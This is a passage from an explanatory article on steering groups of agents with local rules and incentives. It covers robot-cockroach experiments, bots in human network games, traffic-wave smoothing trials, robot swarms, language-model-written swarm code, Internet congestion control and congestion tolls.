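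If the agents are independent, the designer can also calculate the error caused by a finite population. Under the first rule, if a server's target is 40% of 1,000 programs, its share typically differs from the target by about 1.5 percentage points in the long run. The error would be larger if the programs' choices were correlated.

Such rules work when the designer sets the switching probabilities, but they don't cover agents that have their own reasons for choosing, such as traders that respond to one another's strategies or firms that adopt a format because their partners use it. On the ring, the controller could cancel the agents' influence on one another because *f* was known. To do the same here, it would need an equation for how the agents make decisions, including any memory or learning. The open problems di Bernardo lists include models of populations that make discrete choices.

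## Can a few controlled members steer a real group?

In most simulations of leaders and herders, the other agents obey equations that the designer wrote, but real cockroaches, people and motorists don't. Several research teams have therefore placed a few controlled members in a real group and measured whether the others followed.

### Robots among cockroaches

In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, Halloy and colleagues (2007) gave cockroaches two shelters, each big enough for the whole group. Cockroaches prefer darkness, and they stay longer in a shelter when others are there. A small early majority therefore tends to grow until the group settles in one shelter, usually the darker one.

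The researchers put four small robots in with 12 cockroaches, so the robots made up a quarter of the group. According to *Constructing living buildings*, a review of technologies that combine robots with living things, the robots behaved much like cockroaches and wore a chemical coating that the animals accepted. They also responded to the presence of others, but they preferred the lighter shelter.

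Halloy and colleagues wanted the groups to choose the lighter shelter. Groups chose it in 27% of trials without robots and 61% of trials with them. In the other 39% of trials with robots, the group settled in the dark shelter and the robots joined it.

A robot may have to follow a group some of the time in order to lead it. In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) programmed a robotic lure to alternate between going along with a shoal of zebrafish and going against it, so that the fish would accept the lure. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* calls such studies rare and notes that they typically use one robot or very few. *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics* mentions inconsistent results as a common difficulty.

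### Bots in human networks

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. Each player held one of 20 positions in a network, chose one of three colours, and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The group won if it reached a colouring within five minutes where no two neighbours matched. In most of the 230 networks, bots (simple programs) took three of the 20 positions.

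A group can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has two red and two blue neighbours. Switching to red or blue would give either of them two conflicts instead of one, so neither switches, and the group stays stuck until someone makes a move that looks bad.

The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours, but some of them made a fixed share of their moves at random. Bots in central positions that moved at random 10% of the time cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. The bots did not know the solution or see the whole network. People who were not connected to a bot also began to play differently, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

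Influence does not always spread this far. In a public goods game, each player can contribute money to benefit their neighbours. The group does best if everybody contributes, but each player saves money by not contributing. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts added artificial players to networks of 24, some of which always contributed everything and others nothing. People responded to both kinds, but the generous players affected only their direct neighbours.

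Shirado and Christakis had more success by changing who played with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), they studied 1,024 people in 64 networks. Bots that used only local knowledge intervened in the players' choice of partners, and the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, although it usually falls in this type of game. The bots steered the group by changing its network, which most methods for choosing driver nodes treat as fixed.

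### The critical mass that overturns a convention

A convention is a choice that people make because others make it, such as which side of the road to drive on. Committed members use a new convention whatever the others do. The critical mass is the share of committed members above which a group switches to the new convention.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention, using 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired players each proposed a name for the same pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates, who made up about 15% to 35% of the group, began to insist on another. Minorities below 25% failed, while those of 25% or more (at least five confederates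 in a group of 20) won over most or all of the others.

A simple model shows why there can be such a threshold. At every step, each uncommitted member looks at the names that three randomly chosen members have just used and adopts the more common one. Let *p* be the share using the new name and *c* the share of committed members. At least two of the three names are the new one with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so the next share is

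*p*<sub>next</sub> = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

At first only the committed members use the new name. A few others join them, and the spread stalls if *p* reaches a value below one half at which *p*<sub>next</sub> = *p*. Rearranging this condition gives

*c* = *p*(1 − 2*p*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*)].

For *p* between 0 and one half, the right-hand side has a maximum of 1/9, at *p* = 1/4. If more than a ninth of the members are committed, the spread cannot stall, and the whole group converts.

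| Names each member looks at | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |

Members who look at more evidence are less likely to mistake a determined minority for a majority, so it takes a larger minority to convert them. Centola and colleagues expected the critical mass to vary between settings, so 25% is not a general law. Their players had no reason to prefer one name to another, apart from matching their partners. People who would lose money or status by changing would presumably be harder to convert.

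### One car on a ring road

On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars stop. This stop-and-go wave moves backwards along the road and can start without an accident or bottleneck.

Suppose each driver copies the speed changes of the car ahead but makes them 10% larger. After 20 drivers, the changes are 6.7 times as large. On a ring road, they return to the first car and grow again. But if a 21st car passes on less than about 15% of each change, the disturbance shrinks on every lap.

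A car can smooth out stop-and-go traffic by driving at the average speed and using the gap in front of it as a buffer. If the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres per second and ten seconds at a standstill, the follower can drive steadily at 5 metres per second. The gap then grows by 50 metres and closes again.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a ring 260 metres in circumference, with 21 cars in two experiments and 22 in a third. In each, they controlled the speed of one car, about 5% of the traffic. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened ahead. These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing the stop-and-go waves on their own, but may also have made the waves stronger than on an ordinary road.

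In Experiment A, a controller called FollowerStopper held the car at a chosen speed and slowed it when the gap to the car ahead fell below 6 metres, or below 15 metres if the gap was closing at 3 metres per second. In Experiment B, a trained driver followed much the same rule, using a speed that an observer supplied. In Experiment C, another controller set its target speed by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

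| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained driver | C: averaging controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

Traffic was smoother and used less fuel in all three runs. The table is favourable to control, however, because it compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best controlled period. The traffic flow figures are also less convincing than the rest. In Experiment A, flow was highest, at 2,133 cars per hour, after the researchers had switched the controller off. The drivers may have become used to the track.

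The speed also had to be right. FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 metres per second, which almost exactly matched the speed of the traffic. At 8 metres per second, the car kept catching up with the one in front, and the wave came back. The wave also came back when the person in the controlled car resumed normal driving.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES consortium tried to repeat the result in rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the three years of preparation. The consortium used 100 partially automated cars, and 276 cameras recorded all traffic on a 4.2-mile stretch. The cars had to drive in loops to pass the cameras repeatedly. Sending them all along one loop would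 have added about 176 cars per hour to each traffic light on the route, including one where 355 cars an hour already turned left. The planners expected this to cause a long queue, so they divided the fleet between two routes.

The controlled share of the traffic is uncertain. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page gives about 5%, while *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives an expected share of 1–3%, or 30 to 100 human drivers for each controlled car.

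*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's main paper, describes two layers of control. A central computer combined traffic data with reports from the fleet and sent each car a target speed. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's cruise control. In most of the cars, this controller was a neural network that had learned by trial and error in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that early versions saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole. The researchers then rewarded low combined fuel use by the car and the 24 simulated drivers behind it, and the others saved fuel too.

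The central computer received outside traffic data about three minutes late, averaged over all lanes and over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. The trial also had only one day without recorded problems:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on ordinary cruise control | Several faults in a five-car test of the new controller |
| Tuesday | None | Bad weather |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the new controller | Central computer offline for about ten minutes; some cars misjudged their direction |
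| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the new controller | Central computer slow or silent |
| Friday | 100 cars with the new controller | None recorded |

Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car, using data from Wednesday to Friday, because traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison of days with and without control. Close behind a controlled car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel per second. Among vehicles in slower traffic on Friday, a measure of the combined spread of speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

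This is consistent with a smoothing effect but doesn't establish how much fuel the trial saved. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and a slower vehicle takes longer to cover each kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1 gram of fuel per second at 10 metres per second uses 100 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.95 grams per second at 9 metres per second uses about 106. The researchers also didn't assign vehicles at random to places near or far from a controlled car, so other differences in traffic may explain part of the pattern. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

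Hayat and colleagues examined one Toyota as it met a single traffic wave on the Wednesday. The car ran a different controller, based on equations instead of learning. They compared the variance of speeds in the 1,400 metres ahead of the car with the variance behind it.

| Traffic behind the car, up to | Variance compared with traffic ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
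| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The oscillations started to reappear about 600 metres behind the car. This is expected on an open road, where the drivers behind the controlled car amplify small changes again and the wave does not return to that car to be damped a second time. In the earlier example, a change cut to 15% grows back to its original size after 20 drivers, or 600 metres if the cars are 30 metres apart. The wave also passed unhindered through the leftmost lane, which had no controlled cars. But that lane was reserved for cars carrying several people, so its traffic may have differed in other ways.

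The ring-road effect therefore also appeared on the motorway, but it was weaker and local. The variance of speeds fell by 75% to 96% during the best controlled periods on the ring, compared with 52% over 400 metres on the motorway, a figure that comes from one car and one wave.

Larger claims about the trial go beyond this evidence. Vanderbilt University's page says the experiment demonstrated lower fuel consumption for all vehicles in the traffic. The project had aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, gives savings of 15–20%, but only around the controlled cars. An estimate for the whole road would have to include the traffic further back, where the smoothing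 wears off.

### What the experiments had in common

| Group | Controlled share | Knowledge of the other members | Could the target state last by itself? | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockroaches | 25% | Model of how they choose shelters | Yes | Not tested |
| Colouring game | 15% | People try to avoid their neighbours' colours | Yes | Game ended at the solution |
| Naming game | About 15–35% | Model of how people adopt names | Yes | Not tested |
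| Ring road | About 5% | Model of human drivers | No | Wave returned |
| Interstate 24 | 1–5% | Driver models and delayed speed data | No | Waves still common in 2024 |

It was enough for the experimenters to know roughly how members respond to their neighbours, without an exact model of each one, and to have a controlled member that the others would treat as one of their own. The cockroach robots took the most preparation because their designers had to imitate both the animals' scent and their behaviour. The colouring bots needed little more than a rule for reducing conflicts and some randomness.

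Traffic isn't necessarily the easiest group to steer, even though the traffic experiments used the smallest share of controlled members. Cockroaches in one shelter, or people who use the same name, have a reason to stay as they are. Their shared choice is an attractor, so a temporary push can be enough. In dense traffic, an even flow is an equilibrium but not an attractor, because drivers amplify small disturbances. The controlled cars must keep working as long as the traffic is heavy. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of morning traffic data from 2024 on the same stretch of Interstate 24, which was again full of stop-and-go waves.

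In an open system, if a temporary committed minority of 25% can move a group to a new convention, a rival minority of the same size can move it again. Whoever moved it first may need to keep monitoring the group after the committed members have left.

All these groups had little time to adapt. The colouring game lasted five minutes at most, each ring-road run lasted less than ten, and the motorway trial took place over five mornings. Commuters who met the controlled cars every day might learn that these cars leave a gap, and start changing lanes to fill it. The gap absorbs the wave, so a controller that worked for a week could become less effective as drivers got used to it.

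## Can local rules be derived from a desired global outcome?

A designer who programs every agent has more power than someone who can only add a few controlled members to an existing group, but still faces the inverse problem of finding rules for individual agents that produce a desired global outcome. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, consider this even less well understood than the forward problem of predicting the outcome from the rules.

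Simulation helps with the forward problem, because a designer can run the rules and see what happens. But a simulation can't be run backwards from an outcome to the rules that produce it, and there are soon too many possible rules to try them all. Suppose an agent on a grid can see whether each of the eight surrounding squares is occupied, and moves in one of four directions. A rule must pick a direction for each of the 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 situations the agent can face, so there are 4<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>154</sup>, possible rules. Many of these rules may produce the desired outcome, or none may.

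In the two-server model, the designer had to choose only one number. In harder cases, designers narrow the problem by translating a blueprint into rules for one particular kind of robot, assembling programs from parts with proved properties, or using a computer to search a limited set of rules.

### A thousand robots and a picture

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University got 1,024 robots to arrange themselves into shapes on a table. Each robot, called a Kilobot, is about three centimetres wide and slides on vibrating motors. It exchanges infrared messages with robots up to ten centimetres away, and can measure a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

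All the robots receive the same program and a picture of the desired shape. They start in a tightly packed group and proceed as follows:

1. A person places four seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should begin.
2. The seeds send out a number that goes up by one each time a robot passes it on, so each robot learns roughly how far it is from the seeds. By comparing its number with its neighbours' numbers, a robot can tell whether it is on the outer edge of the group.
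3. Robots on the edge set off at random moments, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge until they reach the seeds.
4. A moving robot listens for stationary robots that already know their positions. Once it hears three that do not lie in a straight line, it calculates its own position from the distances.
5. The robot compares its position with the picture. Once inside the shape, it keeps going until it is about to leave the shape again or is next to a stationary robot with the same number. Then it stops, and later robots can use it as a reference point.

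The researchers proved that this method correctly forms any shape without holes, subject to a few restrictions. The proof assumes ideal robots, but rare faults are certain to occur when a thousand real ones run for many hours. A robot with a dead motor, for example, blocks every robot following the edge behind it. The researchers therefore had the robots use their neighbours to detect faults. If a robot's distance to a neighbour does not change when it should, the robot can restart its motors or signal the others to go round it.

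The full group formed two shapes, in about 12 hours each. In these and 11 smaller experiments, the robots finished without human help. But they behaved in ways that idealised models do not predict. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and moving robots pushed stationary ones out of place, which created sharp corners that caused more collisions. Some finished shapes were slightly warped. The method still worked partly because the picture specifies only the outline of the shape, not where each robot ends up.

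A designer still has to give the robots an image of the shape they should form. In National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein said he eventually wanted robots that would form a bridge when they reached water, without being given an image of one, but that roboticists did not really understand how to do that.

### Compiling a blueprint

Werfel and colleagues built robots that construct staircases, towers and walls out of bricks. A robot can climb or descend only one brick at a time and cannot push a brick into a gap between two others, so a single misplaced brick can stop construction.

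Before work begins, a program called a compiler turns the blueprint into a traffic map, a ground plan that gives the final height of each stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks. The compiler assigns the directions row by row. If they form a loop or leave a stack that robots cannot pass through, it goes back and tries another arrangement. It eventually finds a valid map or shows that there is none for the chosen starting point. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of stacks, but typical structures take much less time.

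The robots then walk along the map carrying bricks. A robot may add a brick to the stack it is standing on if three conditions hold:

- The stack has not reached its final height.
- Every stack that leads into it is higher or already finished.
- Every stack that it leads to has the same height, unless the final heights differ by more than one brick, in which case no robot will ever cross between them.

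The robot moves on to the next stack and puts the brick down behind it.

Suppose the blueprint shows three stacks in a row with heights 1, 2 and 1, and the first is already in place. The first robot puts one brick on the middle site. The second robot may not add another there while the third site is empty, because that would create a drop of two bricks, which no robot could descend. It walks on and fills the third site instead. A robot may then add the second brick in the middle.

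Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure, whatever order they arrive in. The robots do not send one another instructions. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, the team explains that each robot can infer from nearby bricks what has happened out of its sight, because all the robots follow the same rules.

The proof covers the rules but does not guarantee that physical robots will carry them out without error. The team had three robots and 48 bricks. In a reliability test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in a row, taking about 20 minutes each time. It attempted 836 basic operations, such as turning on top of a brick, and failed at 16 of them. Each staircase took about 84 operations, so even a 98% success rate meant one or two failures per staircase on average. The researchers corrected small errors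 by hand. Six times they had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it, after problems such as a dusty sensor, a communication fault and a fall.

In two filmed demonstrations lasting 23 and 31 minutes, the three robots worked together without an error, but a person refilled the brick supply. Werfel and colleagues write that robots on a large site would also have to recharge themselves and deal with broken robots and misaligned bricks.

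### Programs made of proved parts

The compiler for the builders is useful only for stacking bricks. Aggregate programming is more general and treats a whole network of devices as one machine. The programmer describes what the network should compute, and software translates this into a program for each device. Each device repeatedly reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest messages, calculates a new value and broadcasts it.

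*Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (Viroli, Audrito and colleagues, 2017) uses three main building blocks. Block G spreads information outwards from a source, block C collects information towards a chosen point, and block T counts a value down over time so that old information can expire.

Suppose five devices stand in a line and the first, a base station, has to count them. With block G, each device after the base station adds one to the distance of the neighbour nearer the base, which gives distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With block C, each device adds one to the total reported by the neighbour further out, which gives totals of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The base station now has the count and can use block G to send it to the others. If the outermost device leaves, the totals change to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The network has measured part of its global state although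 no device has a list of the others.

This program is self-stabilising, which means that once the network and the sensor readings stop changing, it reaches the same correct result from any starting state. Many simple programs are not self-stabilising. Suppose each device broadcasts the highest temperature it has measured or heard of. If a faulty sensor briefly reports 90 degrees, the devices go on repeating 90 to one another after the sensor has recovered. Collecting the maximum with block C avoids this, because each device recalculates it from current readings. Other programs fail because their values oscillate for ever or grow without limit.

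Viroli and colleagues identified a restricted programming language that excludes all these failures, and proved that every program written in it is self-stabilising. Programmers can also replace a block with a faster one that has the same final result, and test the improvement in simulation. *Resiliency with Aggregate Computing* (2016) describes the general strategy as restricting programmers to blocks that keep their good properties when combined. This is a practical answer to Edmonds and Bryson, whose theorem rules out checking every possible program. However, the restriction also excludes some useful programs. For example, Viroli and colleagues' definition excludes devices that synchronise their pulses, because the devices' values never stop changing.

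The guarantee also has no deadline, and it applies only once the surroundings have stopped changing for long enough. A moving swarm may never meet this condition, because its movement keeps changing which robots are within range of each other. The programmer also still has to express the desired outcome as something the network can compute. Aggregate programming solves only the part of the inverse problem that comes after this, by automatically translating the computation into local rules for individual devices.

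### Searching for rules in simulation

In automatic design, the designer supplies only a score for the group's performance, and a computer searches for rules that raise it. One version is neuro-evolution, in which a neural network turns each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. A basic method called EvoStick starts with 100 networks and simulates a swarm using each one. It keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those, and repeats. Each network has 25 inputs and two outputs, so the search adjusts only 50 connection strengths.

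Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, tested whether such rules work outside the simulator. They used 20 small wheeled robots and five missions, such as gathering on one of two black areas or travelling back and forth between food and a nest. They compared several kinds of neuro-evolution with a method called Chocolate, which can only combine six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, with six conditions for switching between them. Each search could use 200,000 simulations. As a baseline, they also let the robots wander at random.

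In simulation, the evolved networks performed about as well as Chocolate's rules, and sometimes better. On the real robots, Chocolate's performance fell much less than that of the networks, which did only marginally better than random wandering. The advanced kinds of neuro-evolution did no better on the robots than EvoStick.

Hasselmann and colleagues think the networks had adapted to details of the simulator. For example, simulated robots slid past walls and one another, while real robots tended to get stuck. Real robots also differ slightly from one another. Chocolate had fewer ways to exploit such details because it could choose among fewer rules. One of the researchers, Mauro Birattari, helped develop the family of methods that Chocolate belongs to, but every method had the same simulator, robots and number of simulations. The missions were simple, so the result does not show that Chocolate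 could design more complicated behaviour.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can write rules without a long search. In *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user types an instruction, such as telling the robots to surround a moving target by spreading out evenly on a circle. Language models turn the instruction into a list of constraints, write a function for each skill the robots need, and check the code. Another model uses a video of a simulation to suggest corrections. The system then installs the code on the robots.

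Ji and colleagues report a success rate of 81% over 1,000 simulated trials of ten tasks. But some of their tests could be passed without completing the task. In the circle task, they measured only the robots' average distance from the target, so robots bunched together on one side would pass. In a task that required all the robots to gather, each robot needed only one other nearby, so scattered pairs would pass. The robots also had central help. A control station assigned each robot its place in the circle task, and an indoor tracking system supplied the positions of neighbours in the experiments with real robots.

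In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) had a swarm request new code from a language model during a task. Their robots form a temporary hierarchy in which information flows up to one leader and commands flow back down. This avoids much of the inverse problem, because the language model can write instructions for the swarm as a whole. The robots had to move forward in formation but had no code for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, the leader sent a description of the situation to the model, DeepSeek R1, and passed the new program to the other robots.

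This worked in 17 of 20 simulations with 34 robots, and in one demonstration with six real ones. In the three failures, the new code had removed the leader's mechanism for detecting stuck robots, so the swarm left some behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating the code the language model may change from the code it may not.

Both teams used language models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would probably write better code, but that would not correct a test that accepts the wrong formation. *Waggle* (2026) applies the idea of local rules to groups of language-model agents. Its agents learn one shared rule for responding to local information. With each decision, an agent can also leave a short record that affects later decisions. The rule is meant to work the same way if the agents' names are swapped, so it cannot depend on any particular agent.

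### How the Internet avoids collapse

The most widely used local rules for a global outcome control how computers send data over the Internet. A sender divides a file into packets, and the receiver acknowledges them as they arrive. Routers queue packets when a link is busy and discard any that arrive when the queue is full. The desired outcome is that senders use the links fully and share them fairly without overloading them, but a sender does not know the capacity of the links or how many others are using them.

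In October 1986 the Internet had the first of a series of collapses. The flow of data between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. As the queues grew, acknowledgements took longer to arrive. Senders treated the delayed packets as lost and sent them again, which lengthened the queues further and filled more and more of the network's capacity with duplicates.

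In 1988, Van Jacobson of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory described a repair, developed with Michael Karels, that changed only the senders' software. Senders now allowed for variations in delay before resending a packet. They also adjusted their window, the number of packets they could have in transit without an acknowledgement. A sender started with one packet and doubled the window every round trip until it neared the network's limit, then added one packet per round trip. It treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halved the window. In Jacobson's first version, it did this by restarting from one packet and climbing quickly to half the old window.

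Adding slowly and cutting by a fraction also brings the senders towards equal shares. Suppose senders A and B have the same round-trip time and share a path with room for 100 packets, including those in the queue. Both detect a loss when their total reaches 100. A starts with a window of 80 and B with 10. After five round trips their windows are 85 and 15, so both halve them, to 42.5 and 7.5, and begin adding again.

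| Loss | A's window just before | B's window just before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Second | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Third | 58.75 | 41.25 | 17.5 |
| Fourth | 54.4 | 45.6 | 8.8 |
| Fifth | 52.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 |

Adding the same number of packets to both windows leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both windows halves it. Losses occur 25 round trips apart. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the senders go from windows of 85 and 15 packets to nearly equal shares in five seconds, without exchanging messages with each other.

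Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain analysed the alternatives in 1989. If both senders increased and reduced their windows by percentages, the ratio of 85 to 15 would never change. If they added and subtracted fixed amounts, the difference of 70 would never shrink.

### What the senders jointly optimise

Jacobson's rule came first, and mathematicians later worked out what global outcome it produces. In the late 1990s Frank Kelly and colleagues, and then Steven Low and others, showed that such rules solve a shared optimisation problem. Each sender behaves as if it gained a certain benefit from its sending rate and incurred a penalty for congestion.

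Let *w* be a sender's window, *T* its round-trip time and *p* the small share of its packets that the network loses. In each round trip, the sender adds one packet to its window. It also loses *pw* packets on average, and each loss cuts the window by *w*/2. The two effects balance when

1 = *pw*²/2, or *w* = √(2/*p*).

The sending rate is *x* = *w*/*T*, so *p* = 2/(*T*²*x*²). This is the derivative of

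*U*(*x*) = −2/(*T*²*x*).

If *U*(*x*) is the sender's benefit from sending at rate *x* and *p* is the price per packet, the sender has settled at the rate where the added benefit of sending slightly faster equals the added charge. When every sender does this, their rates maximise the total benefit possible within the links' capacity. This is an approximation, because it replaces the rising and falling windows with averages.

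The formula also shows how the rule divides a shared link. Senders with the same loss rate have equal windows, so their sending rates are inversely proportional to their round-trip times. A sender with a 20-millisecond round trip gets ten times the rate of one with a 200-millisecond round trip. Whether this division is fair depends on what the designer wanted.

A designer who wants a different division can work in the other direction and derive a rule from it. Suppose the goal is to maximise the sum of *a*<sub>i</sub> ln *x*<sub>i</sub>, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to sender *i*. Each sender can follow the rule

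*x*<sub>i</sub>′ = *k*(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *px*<sub>i</sub>).

Each sender raises its rate steadily and lowers it in proportion to the congestion signals it receives, until its rate *x*<sub>i</sub> equals *a*<sub>i</sub>/*p*, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is its weight and *p* is the price along its path. On a link of 90 megabits per second, two senders with weights 2 and 1 end up with 60 and 30. Each needs to know only its own weight, its own rate and the price. The constant *k*, which sets how fast rates adjust, has to be small if signals arrive slowly, or the rates overshoot and oscillate. In the early 2000s Low and colleagues used this kind of analysis to design FAST TCP, a congestion-control method for fast long-distance links.

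### What the successes depend on

| System | What the agents share | What each agent can measure | Who makes them comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand robots | Program, picture and infrared messages | Its position in relation to the picture | The researchers |
| Brick builders | Program and traffic map | The heights of neighbouring stacks | The researchers |
| Aggregate programs | Program and message format | Its sensor readings and its neighbours' values | Whoever runs the network |
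| Internet senders | Packet format and acknowledgements | Delays and lost packets | Mostly the makers of operating systems |

In each case, the designer turned the global goal into something an agent could check for itself. This was easier because the goals were narrow. An outline or a full queue is much easier to define than a useful bridge.

The agents also shared a protocol, and different owners can agree on one too. Luck and colleagues describe a system for three insurance companies in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany that stored their data differently. Agents representing each company exchanged information about cross-border car accidents under agreed permissions. The time needed to identify a client and a claim fell from six months to two minutes. These companies all wanted the claims settled, but Luck and colleagues expected other systems to contain components whose owners have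 conflicting preferences.

On the Internet, compliance is the weakest condition, because nothing in Jacobson's rule forces a sender to follow it. Suppose A and B each have a window of 50 packets when the path fills up, and A stops responding to losses while B keeps halving its window. After B's third cut, A has 79 of the 100 packets the next time the path is full, and its share keeps growing. A program can also gain an advantage while every connection obeys the rule. If it opens ten connections and a competitor opens one, it gets about 91% of the link. The arrangement has lasted partly because most programs use the operating system's congestion control, so relatively few people decide how most senders behave.

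## Can incentives and norms steer agents that others own?

The operator of an open system cannot rewrite agents that belong to other people. Besides choosing what they observe, it can influence them by changing what an action costs or by forbidding the action. For example, a city that wants less traffic in its centre can charge drivers to enter, or it can close a street.

### Two roads and a toll

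The economist Arthur Pigou discussed the standard example in 1920. Drivers can reach a town by two roads. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and an hour if all of them do.

The short road is never slower than the long one. Drivers who care only about their own journeys therefore all take it, and everyone travels for an hour. For any other split, the average journey in hours is

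(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²,

which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers then travel for an hour and half for 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes. This split does not last by itself, because any driver on the long road could save time by switching.

A toll on the short road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time keeps the traffic evenly split. Travel time plus toll then comes to an hour on either road, so nobody gains by switching. The general rule is to charge each driver for the delay that driver causes to others. If *c*(*x*) is a road's travel time when its traffic is *x*, the toll is *x* times *c*′(*x*), the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. On the short road *c*′(*x*) is 1, so the toll at *x* = ½ is worth 30 minutes. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) shows that such tolls make the best traffic pattern an equilibrium in any road network, provided each driver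 is a tiny part of the traffic.

The toll does not have to be exact:

| Toll, in minutes of a driver's time | Share on the short road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 49 minutes |
| 30 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 45 | 25% | 49 minutes |
| 60 | 0% | 60 minutes |

A toll half the size of the best one still achieves three-quarters of the possible saving in travel time. But the drivers gain nothing unless they get the money back. With the best toll, each driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour, either as an hour of travel or as half an hour of travel plus a toll worth half an hour. The whole benefit is in the revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver if the city shares it among them all.

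To set the toll in money, the city has to know how much drivers value their time, which varies from driver to driver. Suppose the value of an hour is spread evenly across drivers from €10 to €30. A toll of €10 then produces the even split, because half the drivers would pay more than €10 to save half an hour. The city could find this toll by feedback, raising it when more than half the traffic takes the short road and lowering it when less than half does. The changes have to be small, or too many drivers will switch at once, like the programs at the two servers.

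Stockholm tried a real congestion charge for seven months in 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the time of day, to pass any of 18 points on the roads into the inner city. Jonas Eliasson, the scheme's architect, reports in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* that traffic past these points fell by 22% and returned almost to its old level when the trial ended. The city made the charge permanent in 2007, after a referendum. In *The Stockholm congestion charges*, Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) found that, allowing for outside influences, the reduction had grown slightly by 2011.

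Eliasson contributed to both accounts and has an interest in the scheme's success. Still, traffic fell when charging started and rose when it stopped, which is hard to explain any other way. Drivers also had five years to find ways round the charge, compared with five mornings in the motorway trial on Interstate 24. But the effect of the charging trial lasted only as long as the charge, as with the controlled car on the ring road.

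### How much selfish choice can cost

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses because its agents choose for themselves. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any plan could achieve. For Pigou's two roads it is 60/45, or 4/3.

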